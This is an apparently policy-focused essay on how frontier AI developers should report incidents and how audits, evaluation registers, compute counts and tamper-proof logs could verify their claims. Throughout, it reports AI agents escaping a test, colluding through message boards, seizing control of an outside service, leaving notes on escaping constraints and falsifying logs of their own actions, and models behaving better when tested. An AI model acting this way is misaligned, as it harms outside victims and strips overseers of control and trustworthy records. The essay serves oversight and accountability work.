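- conditions at the plant beforehand, including anything already out of order that contributed
- dates and approximate times
- the cause of each failure or human error, if known
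- how staff discovered each failure
- how the safety systems responded
- the consequences for safety
- what the operator will do to prevent a repeat
- earlier similar events at the same plant
- someone the regulator can call for more information

An AI developer should write its account for an expert who knows how developers train and test models but has never worked at the company. Vague prose would fail the standard, and so would a list of technical events that doesn't explain how they were connected.

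OpenAI's report meets much of this standard. An outside expert could follow the order of events and see which technical controls failed. But the expert would not learn why the on-call staff thought on June 27 that they could let the test continue, what they knew about the earlier events, or who could have overruled them. The nuclear rule requires an explanation of human errors as well as mechanical ones. OpenAI says it is reviewing these processes separately.

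In an earlier answer that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI said it had formal response plans, with escalation thresholds and on-call rotations. After the breach, it said it was developing thresholds for escalating misbehavior such as attempts to get past a boundary. The earlier answer may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the thresholds it mentioned covered a model breaking out of a test.

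The requirement to mention earlier similar events would have been especially useful. Using facts that OpenAI later published, a near-miss report on July 8 might have read:

> On July 5 we found that agents in a hacking test had taken administrator control of an internal service. We have rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses we found, and we restarted testing on July 7. We know of two related events. In late May, one of our teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led us to agents using a message board during a test, and our on-call staff advised that we did not need to stop it. We do not yet know how the agents learned to cooperate, or whether they could do so again through the new service.

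The last sentence raises an obvious question for both OpenAI and the regulator to answer before testing continues. The agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt service that same day.

### A report in stages

The Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring developers to find the root cause by a tight deadline will produce unreliable reports. The Hugging Face case supports this, since the accepted explanation of the motive was still changing five weeks after OpenAI discovered the breach. Developers should therefore have to report different information at different times.

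| Stage | When it is due | Fixed entries | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within 24 hours of discovery if the activity may be continuing or people may be in danger; otherwise 72 hours | Time of discovery; models; whether in training, testing or use; outside organizations affected and when the developer told them; whether the activity has stopped; records preserved | What the developer knows, suspects and does not know |
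| Interim account | At least every four weeks until the final account | Updated timeline; date of each correction | Order of events; possible causes and the evidence for each; earlier similar events |
| Final account | Within 60 days of discovery, with a supplement if the investigation continues | Full timeline; share of the relevant activity that the investigation covered | Cause, including decisions by staff; how each safeguard performed; fixes; disagreements with outside investigators |
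| Follow-up | Six months after the final account, and again until every fix is complete | Status of each fix; test results; similar events since | Why any fix is late or has changed; whether the fixes worked |

The 60 days run from discovery, as in the nuclear rule. The EU counts from the day the incident is resolved, which gives a developer a reason to keep it open. OpenAI published its final report 37 days after it linked its agents to the breach, so 60 days seems reasonable even for a complicated case. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months but thinks a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

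An interim account needs dated corrections. OpenAI did this reasonably well by adding updates dated July 29 and August 26 to its first public notice. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that changing an account is a sign of failure only if the company does it silently. By mid-August, for example, OpenAI had said that its forthcoming model Astra was not involved. In its final report it added that a different model from the same family had taken part in the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. Both statements can be true, but a customer waiting for Astra would also have wanted to know the second.

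A follow-up report is needed because a final account consists partly of promises. In its August report, OpenAI said it was working on a way to stop tests automatically if staff did not respond to an alert. Less than four weeks later, in the training run of September 20, the expected automatic stop did not happen. OpenAI had given no completion date for the new system, so readers could not tell whether it was late, did not cover training runs or had failed. They could have learned this from a follow-up report that gave a date and a test result for each fix.

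## Why are narratives hard to check when no one has audited the numbers?

A reader can test a company's explanation only against information that the company could not adjust to fit it. In finance, audited accounts often serve this purpose because they come out after managers have made their claims and can show those claims to be false. No such accounts follow a frontier developer's explanations, and the developer alone holds most of the records that would prove them right or wrong.

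### How later figures discipline earlier words

Suppose a manager learns in January that profit will fall this year. If he tells investors it will rise, he can sell his own shares for $2 million more than they are worth. If investors later discover the lie from the year's accounts, he will lose his job and his reputation, which are worth $10 million to him. He gains by lying only if the chance of exposure is below 20 percent. With an independent auditor, the chance might be 60 percent, so the lie would cost him $6 million on average. If he can adjust the accounts to match what he said, the chance might be 5 percent, and the lie would cost him only $500,000 on average.

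Investors can work this out too, so without an auditor they have reason to ignore what any manager tells them in January, and an honest manager cannot convince them. Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2010), in *Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure as Complements*, trace this argument to the economists Crawford and Sobel, who showed in 1982 that a listener may learn nothing from claims nobody can verify.

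Gigler and Hemmer (1998) modeled how mandatory accounts solve this problem. *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure* (Frankel, Kalay and colleagues, 2017) explains that investors in this model use the accounts, an imperfect signal, to check whether managers told the truth earlier. When the system works, the manager is truthful in January, the share price adjusts at once, and the accounts contain little news when they arrive. Investors believed the January statement only because the accounts were coming, even though the accounts look redundant by the time they are published.

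The checked figures can therefore arrive long after the narrative. Frankel and colleagues suggest that regulators can put less weight on how quickly mandatory reports appear and more on how reliable they are, because reliable reports encourage managers to speak earlier. A developer could explain an incident within days, knowing that an auditor would check the year's incident count months later.

Requiring figures too often might backfire. *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity*, by Fu, Kraft and Zhang, cites another result from Gigler and Hemmer, that managers who have to report more often may volunteer less information. The paper's own study of US companies from 1951 to 1973 is more reassuring, because it found that the information gap between well-informed and other investors narrowed when companies reported more often.

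In the United States, auditors check a company's annual statements but not its quarterly ones. Researchers have found that managers tended to overstate income in the first three quarters and delay bad news until the fourth, and that deliberate earnings management was the most likely reason. Frontier developers face no comparable year-end audit that would reveal such a bias.

### Do better audits make managers more candid?

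Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012) tested the theory by comparing companies' audit fees with their managers' voluntary earnings forecasts. They took the fees as a measure of how thoroughly the auditor checks. Companies that committed to higher fees issued more frequent, specific, timely and accurate forecasts, and investors reacted more strongly to those forecasts.

This is what the theory predicts, but companies choose both their auditors and their forecasts. A well-run company might spend more on auditing and also forecast more carefully, without either causing the other. Forecasting could also affect audit fees. Krishnan, Pevzner and Sengupta, in *How do auditors view managers' disclosure strategy?*, likewise found that companies with more frequent and more precise forecasts pay higher fees, perhaps because auditors charge more for clients that forecast. Ball and colleagues adjusted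 statistically for such problems and found no sign that the risk of lawsuits explained the pattern, but their test is still stronger evidence of an association than of a cause.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen provided a better test. Andersen was one of the largest US accounting firms until 2002, when its role in the Enron and WorldCom scandals put it out of business. Its clients had to find new auditors, who were stricter. According to research that Frankel and colleagues cite, frauds from 2001 and 2002 were about four times as likely to come to light at former Andersen clients as at other companies.

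Frankel and colleagues compared these clients with other companies before and after the switch. Relative to the others, the former Andersen clients increased the number of forecasts they issued by 13.0 percent of the sample average, and the precision of their forecasts by 14.1 percent. Share prices responded more strongly to their forecasts, and bad news seems to have come out sooner. In the published version, Frankel, Kalay and colleagues (2022) add that the clients whose financial reporting improved most also increased their disclosure most.

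A company that had used Enron's auditor might have disclosed more simply to reassure investors. Frankel and colleagues argue that the first wave of this reassurance came before the switch, so it would not count towards the increase they measured. Some of it could have continued afterwards, but their study is still much better evidence of cause than the study of fees.

Neither study shows what would happen at an AI company. Andersen's clients went from a weak audit to a stronger one, under accounting rules that already existed. Ball and colleagues also warn that the effect is probably weaker for nonfinancial statements. The accounts directly confirm or refute an earnings forecast, but they seldom settle a claim about why something happened or how safe a product is.

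### Six claims and the records behind them

An invented developer might write this about a new model:

> In June, the model got past its network restrictions in three test runs because we had set up one server incorrectly. We consider the remaining risk low. We will not release the next model until we have tested the new restrictions. The model gets past restrictions less often than its predecessor did. Our cyber and biological tests raised no other concerns.

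Each sentence needs a different kind of evidence. In the table, "outsider" means a customer, investor or journalist. The EU's AI Office can demand more evidence, and so could a state attorney general who opened an investigation.

| Claim | Kind | Record that would confirm or refute it | Can an outsider get it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs got past the restrictions | Countable fact | Logs of every test run in June | No, unless the developer invites an evaluator |
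| An incorrectly set up server was the reason | Cause | The server's change history; new runs with and without the fault | No |
| The remaining risk is low | Judgement | The evidence staff had at the time, their definition of "low", and any objections | Rarely; a safety framework may define the term |
| The next model will wait for tests | Intention | Dates of the tests and of the release | Only the release date |
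| It happens less often than with the last model | Comparison | Results for both models under the same conditions | Only if both models are available and the developer has published the test |
| No other concerns, with no mention of other kinds of test | Silence | A complete list of the tests the developer ran | No |

The count is the easiest claim to refute, since a fourth run in the logs would be enough. The logs alone can't establish the cause. They might confirm that the server was misconfigured and that the model got out, but the model might have found another way out even if the server had been set up properly. To check the cause, the developer would have to rerun the test with and without the fault. If the model got out in 12 of 4,000 runs with the fault and 11 of 4,000 without it, the explanation would probably be wrong.

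Readers can eventually check whether a developer did what it said it intended to do, although a developer that breaks a promise may have been sincere when making it. A judgement that the risk is "low" may never be checkable, because no event would prove it wrong. The developer could fix this by forecasting that the model would get past the new restrictions in fewer than 1 of every 10,000 runs over the next three months. That would be much closer to an earnings forecast, the kind of disclosure for which Ball and colleagues think audited figures work best. But someone other than the developer would still have to check the count.

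### What a developer leaves out

Silence is the hardest of the six to check. An evaluator who starts from the developer's report can confirm everything in it and still miss what was left out. If the developer ran 15 tests and described the 12 with the best results, the evaluator could repeat all 12, get the same scores and find nothing wrong. To discover the other three, the evaluator would need a list of all the tests, made by someone with no reason to leave any out. The agents' message board served as such a list for Wijk and colleagues, who might otherwise never have known how much was missing from OpenAI's first set of records.

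Leaving out failed attempts can also make a true statement almost worthless. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of passing a safety test on each attempt. If the developer runs the test ten times, the model has an 89 percent chance of passing at least once. After a single pass, the developer could truthfully write that the model passed. A reader who knew the results of all ten attempts would draw a very different conclusion.

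Researchers who build AI systems to do science have the same problem. In their survey, Ding and colleagues warn that the system or its makers may have picked a published result from many attempts. Of 24 such systems, 83 percent came with their code, but only 38 percent came with the execution records or random starting values that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. Most of these were research projects, whose makers publish to convince other scientists. Companies with trade secrets to protect are unlikely to disclose more in their safety reports unless someone requires it.

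### Three incidents out of how many?

A count of incidents means little unless the reader knows how many times something could have gone wrong. Two developers might both write that "in three cases, an agent tried to get round its restrictions". If the first ran its agents 1,000 times and the second 1,000,000 times, the rates are 0.3 percent and 0.0003 percent.

Three events are too few to estimate either rate precisely. If the runs are independent, the first developer's true rate is probably between 0.6 and 8.8 per 1,000, and the second's between 0.6 and 8.8 per million. Even at the low end of the first range and the high end of the second, the first developer's agents would be about 70 times as likely to misbehave as the second's. A developer that saw no incidents in 1,000 runs could still have a true rate as high as 3 per 1,000.

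The developer also has to say which runs it counted. If it can choose, it has a reason to count as many as possible, because that lowers the reported rate. Suppose only 2,000 of the second developer's million runs gave the agent tools that could reach the internet, and the rest were short requests for text. If all three attempts happened in those 2,000 runs, the relevant rate is 0.15 percent, which is much closer to the first developer's.

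The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how hard it looked. If its monitors cover a fifth of all runs and catch half of the attempts in those runs, three known attempts suggest about 30 in total. A developer with poor monitoring would report fewer incidents than a careful rival and look safer. The monitoring duty that OpenAI has asked California to impose would reduce this advantage. A developer should still have to state what share of runs it monitors and how many planted attempts its monitors catch.

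### Figures and rules that rest on the developer's judgement

Some published figures that look like counts are collections of judgements. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to judge whether Claude had led each piece of work.

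An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had added up the ratings correctly without learning whether the ratings themselves were right. A model may be a poor judge of its own contribution. Wijk and colleagues found that the model they used to read agents' records often favored the agent whose record it was reading. If the raters and their instructions stayed the same, a constant bias would distort the 26 percent more than the increase. The index would be much easier to trust if outside engineers rated a random sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings, and Anthropic published how often the engineers and the models agreed.

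Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued in June that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring it takes direct evidence from inside the companies. That is probably right, so the public depends on the companies for one of the figures it most needs.

A dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, depended on judgement in a different way. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI had classed the model as its first with a "high" cyber risk. The Midas Project said that, because of this rating, the framework required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did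 not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that its own experts agreed.

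OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the framework required, so a complete record of OpenAI's safeguards would not have settled the argument. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The two sides also disagreed about how autonomous the model was. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The state Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

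After the breach of Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models it used internally. The Midas Project had argued in February that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This is a sensible standard for any safety framework, because an auditor can check whether a company kept a promise only if the company decided what the promise meant before it knew the result.

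### What outsiders can check now

Readers can look for contradictions within a document. If a developer reports that its model completed 31 percent of 20 tasks, and each task is either passed or failed, the figures contradict each other, because 6 tasks would be 30 percent and 7 would be 35 percent. Readers can also ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as METR (2026) did with the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research.

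METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed them, and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still made both criticisms after taking account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

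This kind of review can show that an argument is weak, but not that a well-argued account is true. A developer could describe a well-designed survey and invent the results. Comparing a document with earlier versions has a similar limit. Zhu could show that developers had quietly dropped some commitments, but not whether they had kept the rest.

Victims and outside evaluators are more useful because they may have their own records. Hugging Face had evidence of the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret for long. But a near miss inside a developer's systems usually has no victim to report it, and an evaluator depends on the developer for access.

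Employees are an outsider's best chance of learning about an omission, because they may know about a test or incident that the company left out. On August 4, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the breach and quoted press accounts from people with inside knowledge. According to these accounts, an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection laws. OpenAI's full report came out three weeks later.

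SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks or violations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani et al.) had recommended this, along with safe harbors, which legally protect outside evaluators. But each employee sees only part of a company, may misunderstand it or have a grievance, and may not come forward at all. If nobody contradicts a developer's account for a year, readers can't tell whether it was accurate or whether everyone who knew better kept quiet.

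### Is the threat of a penalty enough?

The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that California's law provides no systematic way to verify that companies comply. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and its Attorney General's suspicions, so ARI expects it to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the removal of this requirement among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

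A developer risks a penalty under the law if it makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to check what it publishes. As in the manager's case, the strength of that reason depends on the chance and consequences of being caught. If one false statement in ten comes to light, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation means an expected fine of at most $100,000 per false statement.

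Besides the fine, a developer caught lying could lose customers, face claims under consumer protection law or, if it had sold shares to the public, be sued by investors. These losses could be far larger than the fine, but like the fine, they depend on somebody discovering the lie. They are most likely to deter a false count, because many employees may have seen the logs and any one of them could prove it wrong. They do much less to deter a vague judgement, or the omission of a test that only a few people know the developer ran.

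Even supporters of SB 53's approach want more verification. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by Ziosi and a dozen others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risk and disclose their evidence while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. It defends this as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy, but concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's contributors know the subject well, but some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives developers' reports, so not all of them are still independent.

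ARI has the better argument about routine compliance. Liability helps when somebody already has evidence of a lie, but it doesn't produce the evidence. If checks raised the chance of exposure from one in ten to one in two, the expected fine would rise as much as if California increased the maximum from $1 million to $5 million. Checks would also reveal more false statements in time for readers to act on the truth, which a larger fine could not do.

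## What could supply audited numbers for AI development?

Developers already hold most of the records that an auditor would need. An auditor could check much of what developers now write against four of these: the compute used for each training run, a register of every evaluation that staff started, incident counts alongside the number of agent runs, and preserved logs. But no US law requires an independent audit before 2028, and auditors have few agreed rules for counting any of these.

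| Record | Who holds it | Counting rule it needs | Claims it would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per run | Developer; cloud company, if the developer rents its chips | Which stages of training count | "The new model is only slightly larger"; "we paused for two weeks" |
| Register of evaluations started | Developer, ideally with a dated copy elsewhere | What counts as starting a test, and when a rerun is a new entry | "Our tests raised no other concerns" |
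| Incidents and agent runs | Developer; customers, for their own use | What counts as one incident and as one run | "It happens less often than with the last model" |
| Preserved logs | Developer; cloud company, in part | What to keep, for how long, and who may alter it | "Three runs got past the restrictions because of one server" |

### Two ways to count compute

An auditor can estimate a run's compute from the model or from the hardware. The first method uses a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Two of the six run the model, and the other four calculate how to adjust it. By this rule, training a hypothetical model that uses 5 × 10¹¹ parameters for each token on 4 × 10¹³ tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

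The second method starts from the chips. The developer ran 50,000 of them for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the chips averaged 40 percent of that.

| Method | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Hardware | 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 5,184,000 | 1.04 × 10²⁶ |

The hardware figure is about 14 percent lower, and the auditor has to find out why. The same chips would have reached 1.2 × 10²⁶ if they had run at 46 percent of their maximum speed, or for 69 days. The auditor would therefore compare the developer's utilization figure with measurements from the chips, and its dates with the cloud company's bills and the job scheduler's records. The developer may have left out nine days on a second group of machines, counted tokens that it prepared but never used, or done some of the arithmetic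 in a less precise format that lets chips work faster.

A gap would be more suspicious if the hardware had done far more operations than the model needed, because the developer might have used the same chips for another run and not reported it.

Both figures exceed the 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws, but the hardware figure barely does. At 38 percent utilization it would be 0.98 × 10²⁶, so an error of two percentage points in the utilization estimate could change whether a developer using this method thought the laws covered its model.

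### What counts toward the threshold

Under the Illinois General Assembly's counting rule, total compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The rule does not mention abandoned runs or synthetic data (training text generated by another model).

These items could decide whether the law applies to a smaller model. Suppose a developer trains a model with the same number of active parameters on 3 × 10¹³ tokens. In RL, the model generates 3 × 10¹² tokens of attempts and is then trained on them. The developer also abandoned an earlier run a tenth of the way through, and used a model of the same size to generate 5 × 10¹² tokens of the training data. Generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed to run the model.

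| Activity | Operations (× 10²⁶) | Running total (× 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| RL: learning from the attempts | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| RL: writing the attempts | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| Abandoned run | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Writing synthetic data | 0.05 | 1.16 |

Pre-training and learning from the attempts leave the model just below the threshold, and counting any one of the other three items would put it over. On an ordinary reading, the compute for generating the attempts counts, because the model can't do RL without them. But a developer could argue that this stage produces data and that only the learning is training. The abandoned run is harder to include, since the final model uses nothing from it. A recital to the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the same model could have a larger official total under EU law than under Illinois law.

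A form with a separate line for each of the five amounts could largely avoid this argument. A regulator would still need a legal rule for the threshold, but a reader comparing two models could add up the same items for both.

Daily compute figures would be more useful than a total for checking a developer's account. Daily figures for each run would have shown when OpenAI's two-week pause began in the summer of 2026, and whether its largest run had already started. Readers could have used them to catch a false account of the pause's dates, though not to learn the reason for it.

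### A register of evaluations

A developer could keep a register of evaluations with an entry for every attempt, so passing a safety test on the tenth attempt would leave ten entries. Staff would make each entry before the test began, recording the date, model version, test, harness and planned number of tasks. They would later add the result or the reason for stopping early. An auditor could then compare the register with the tests in the system card and ask about any missing tests.

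The auditor also has to check that the register is complete. Every test uses compute, so the records of jobs on the developer's machines provide an independent list to check it against. If the register has 15 entries and the job records show 18 occasions when someone ran a model with testing software, the developer has to explain why three are missing from the register.

Engineers often try a handful of tasks to see whether the software works, and a register that included every such trial would be too long to use. A rule could exempt any trial that uses up to 5 percent of a test's tasks, which is 10 tasks in a test of 200. The rule would have to add together trials of the same test on the same model. Otherwise a developer could run the whole test in twenty pieces and register none of them.

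A developer could also fill in the register after seeing the results. To prevent this, it could send each entry to an outside body when the test starts, much as medical researchers register clinical trials before they enroll patients. The entry could leave out any dangerous details of the test.

A register of tests can be complete even if the tests are weak. Davies and Bearman audited developers' disclosures about models' written reasoning and found that the developers rely mainly on private tests and settings, which outsiders can't easily reproduce. An outsider would need the raw reasoning text to check the scores. Davies and Bearman recommend that someone with deeper access repeat their audit, either an evaluator working inside the developers or an independent verification organization of the kind California plans to designate.

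### Incidents per run, or per hour

An incident rate needs rules for counting both incidents and runs. In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent counts as one run, OpenAI could report a rate of about 0.08 percent by counting the attack as one incident, or about 58 percent by counting each agent that joined. The first rate would obscure the scale of the attack, and the second would make one connected event look like hundreds of independent ones. A developer should report both the number of events and the number of agents in each.

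Runs also vary in length. Suppose a developer has 3 incidents in 6,000 sessions of 8 hours, then raises the limit to 24 hours and has 6 incidents in the next 6,000 sessions. The rate per session has doubled, but the rate per hour has fallen by a third, because the agents worked for 48,000 hours in the first period and 144,000 in the second. A developer that could choose which rate to report would choose the hourly one and write that its agents had become safer. A customer who plans to use 24-hour sessions would want the rate per session.

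An auditor could also measure what share of escape attempts a developer's monitors catch by staging harmless ones without telling the monitoring staff. Readers would then not have to rely on the developer's own figure. The measured share could be used to adjust the incident count for missed attempts, but the adjusted count would probably still be too low, because real attempts may be harder to spot than staged ones.

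### Logs that nobody can rewrite

An auditor needs the original logs to check the other three records, which are mostly summaries of those logs. OpenAI lost some of its agents' messages when it changed software, which supports GovAI's call for developers to preserve data.

Existing record-keeping rules mostly cover documents. Illinois requires a developer to keep each audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward. Under California's *AB 1405*, an auditor must keep the evidence for its results for at least 10 years. Neither rule directly requires the developer to keep the logs until an audit.

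Preserved logs also need protection against changes. A developer could compute a hash of each day's logs, which is a short string of characters derived from their contents, and deposit it with an outsider. If anyone later altered the logs, their hash would no longer match the deposited one. The outsider would learn nothing about the contents, so the developer would not have to reveal trade secrets.

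The fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the logs since the developer lodged it, not that they were accurate to begin with. Wijk and colleagues found agents that had falsified part of the record of their own actions, so the software that writes the logs has to run where the agents can't reach it. Keeping every log would be expensive for a developer with millions of runs, so a rule might require full logs for tests and incidents and a random sample of the rest.

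### Who would do the checking?

By December 2026, governments and developers had proposed several kinds of checker, but few had begun work.

| Checker | What it can examine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's independent auditors | A developer's compliance with its main disclosure duties | Annual audits required from January 2028 |
| California's registered auditors | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | Register due by January 2029; no audit required |
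| California's verification organizations | The risks of an AI model or system | Criteria due by January 2028; use is voluntary |
| New York's new research center | Advanced AI systems, and developers' safety frameworks | Launched |
| EU AI Office | Information and models, on demand | Powers began in August 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to show them | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 |

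Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large developer that fails to arrange its annual audit can face the same penalties as one that fails to publish its safety framework. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and forbid notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation, assesses the developer's internal controls and describes the information it reviewed. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

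The audit covers the section of the Act that requires the safety framework and the transparency report and bans false or misleading statements. An auditor that took the ban seriously would have to check the developer's statements against its records, which readers can't do now. A less demanding auditor could confirm only that each document exists and that the developer has a process for approving it. The Act's wording seems to allow either approach.

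The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor would examine incidents mainly through the framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. The state at first receives only the redacted report. Officials can request more, but the developer may still remove trade secrets and some other material.

California passed two laws on auditors on September 9, 2026, but neither requires an AI developer to have an audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the one on registering auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct audits of the controls that state law requires for an AI system. An auditor's report must list its limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. This would help readers see what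 an audit left out. If an auditor checked 12 tests and the developer refused to show it three others, the report would have to mention the refusal.

The second law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organizations, which would assess the risks of AI models. An earlier version gave developers a strong incentive to use one, because in a lawsuit over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. The final law says only that an audit that followed one of the identified standards is relevant to such a case. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the system as voluntary and says it takes effect on January 1.

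The Paypers (2026) reports that a new center at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help New York's new AI office review developers' safety frameworks. The center and the EU's AI Office have a great advantage over an ordinary auditor because the developer neither chooses nor pays them. The EU office can also demand information and require access to a model, but by December it had held those powers for only four months.

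In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a test begin, ask why staff had stopped it, and read the logs before anyone had written an account of them. But the developer could end the arrangement, and the evaluator might become reluctant to criticize people they work with every day. For the public to benefit, the evaluator would need a right to publish that the developer could not withdraw. In November, Davies and Bearman still described embedded evaluators as people who might repeat their audit, and cited no results from them.

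Congress could override some state laws on outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft of a bill that would do this, one of several competing proposals. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to tell the department about certain imminent risks.

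### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence so far of what an outsider with access can add. The first, published in October (METR 2025), examined Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning that a model might act on its own in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR agreed. It looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's case, whereas an independent investigator would have built its own case from scratch.

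Anthropic gave METR much more than it made public, including the unredacted report, an internal review by a team whose job is to challenge Anthropic's safety claims, written answers to questions, and interviews with important staff (METR, 2025). For a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also judged the redactions, including whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were good and whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's (METR, 2026).

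The two organizations again agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, though METR found several parts of the argument weak. METR (2026) disagreed most about the tests of whether Opus 4.6 behaved as its developer intended. The model might have behaved better because it recognized that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor bad behavior the tests had missed and suspected there was more.

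The next review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is the clearest example of an outsider correcting a number. Anthropic had surveyed 16 of its staff on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

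METR learned from Anthropic's correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so 15 of the 16 people had said the model was unlikely to meet the threshold. A reader of the published report could not have discovered this. The 15 answers were also less informative than they seemed. The lowest option on the form was a chance below 50 percent, so someone who thought the chance was 45 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1 percent.

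METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field of research. The review of sabotage risk was also based partly on the weeks that Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without a major incident. That kind of evidence isn't available on the day a model is released. If METR had been asked to approve the release using only Anthropic's report on automated research, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

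These reviews fell short of an audit in two ways. METR did not see all the original records, and it received only summaries of the five follow-up conversations. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review on automated research, though it did not do so or remove anything. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive details but not block a review. In its later study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in previous work of this kind. It tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

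Outside review has not become routine even at Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. The Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the blogger thezvi (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

### Levels of assurance

Readers could easily mistake a review like METR's for a guarantee. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by a former OpenAI policy chief, wants auditors to state how much confidence their work can support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

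| Level | What it involves | Is it feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses particular systems | Yes; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the whole company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
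| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
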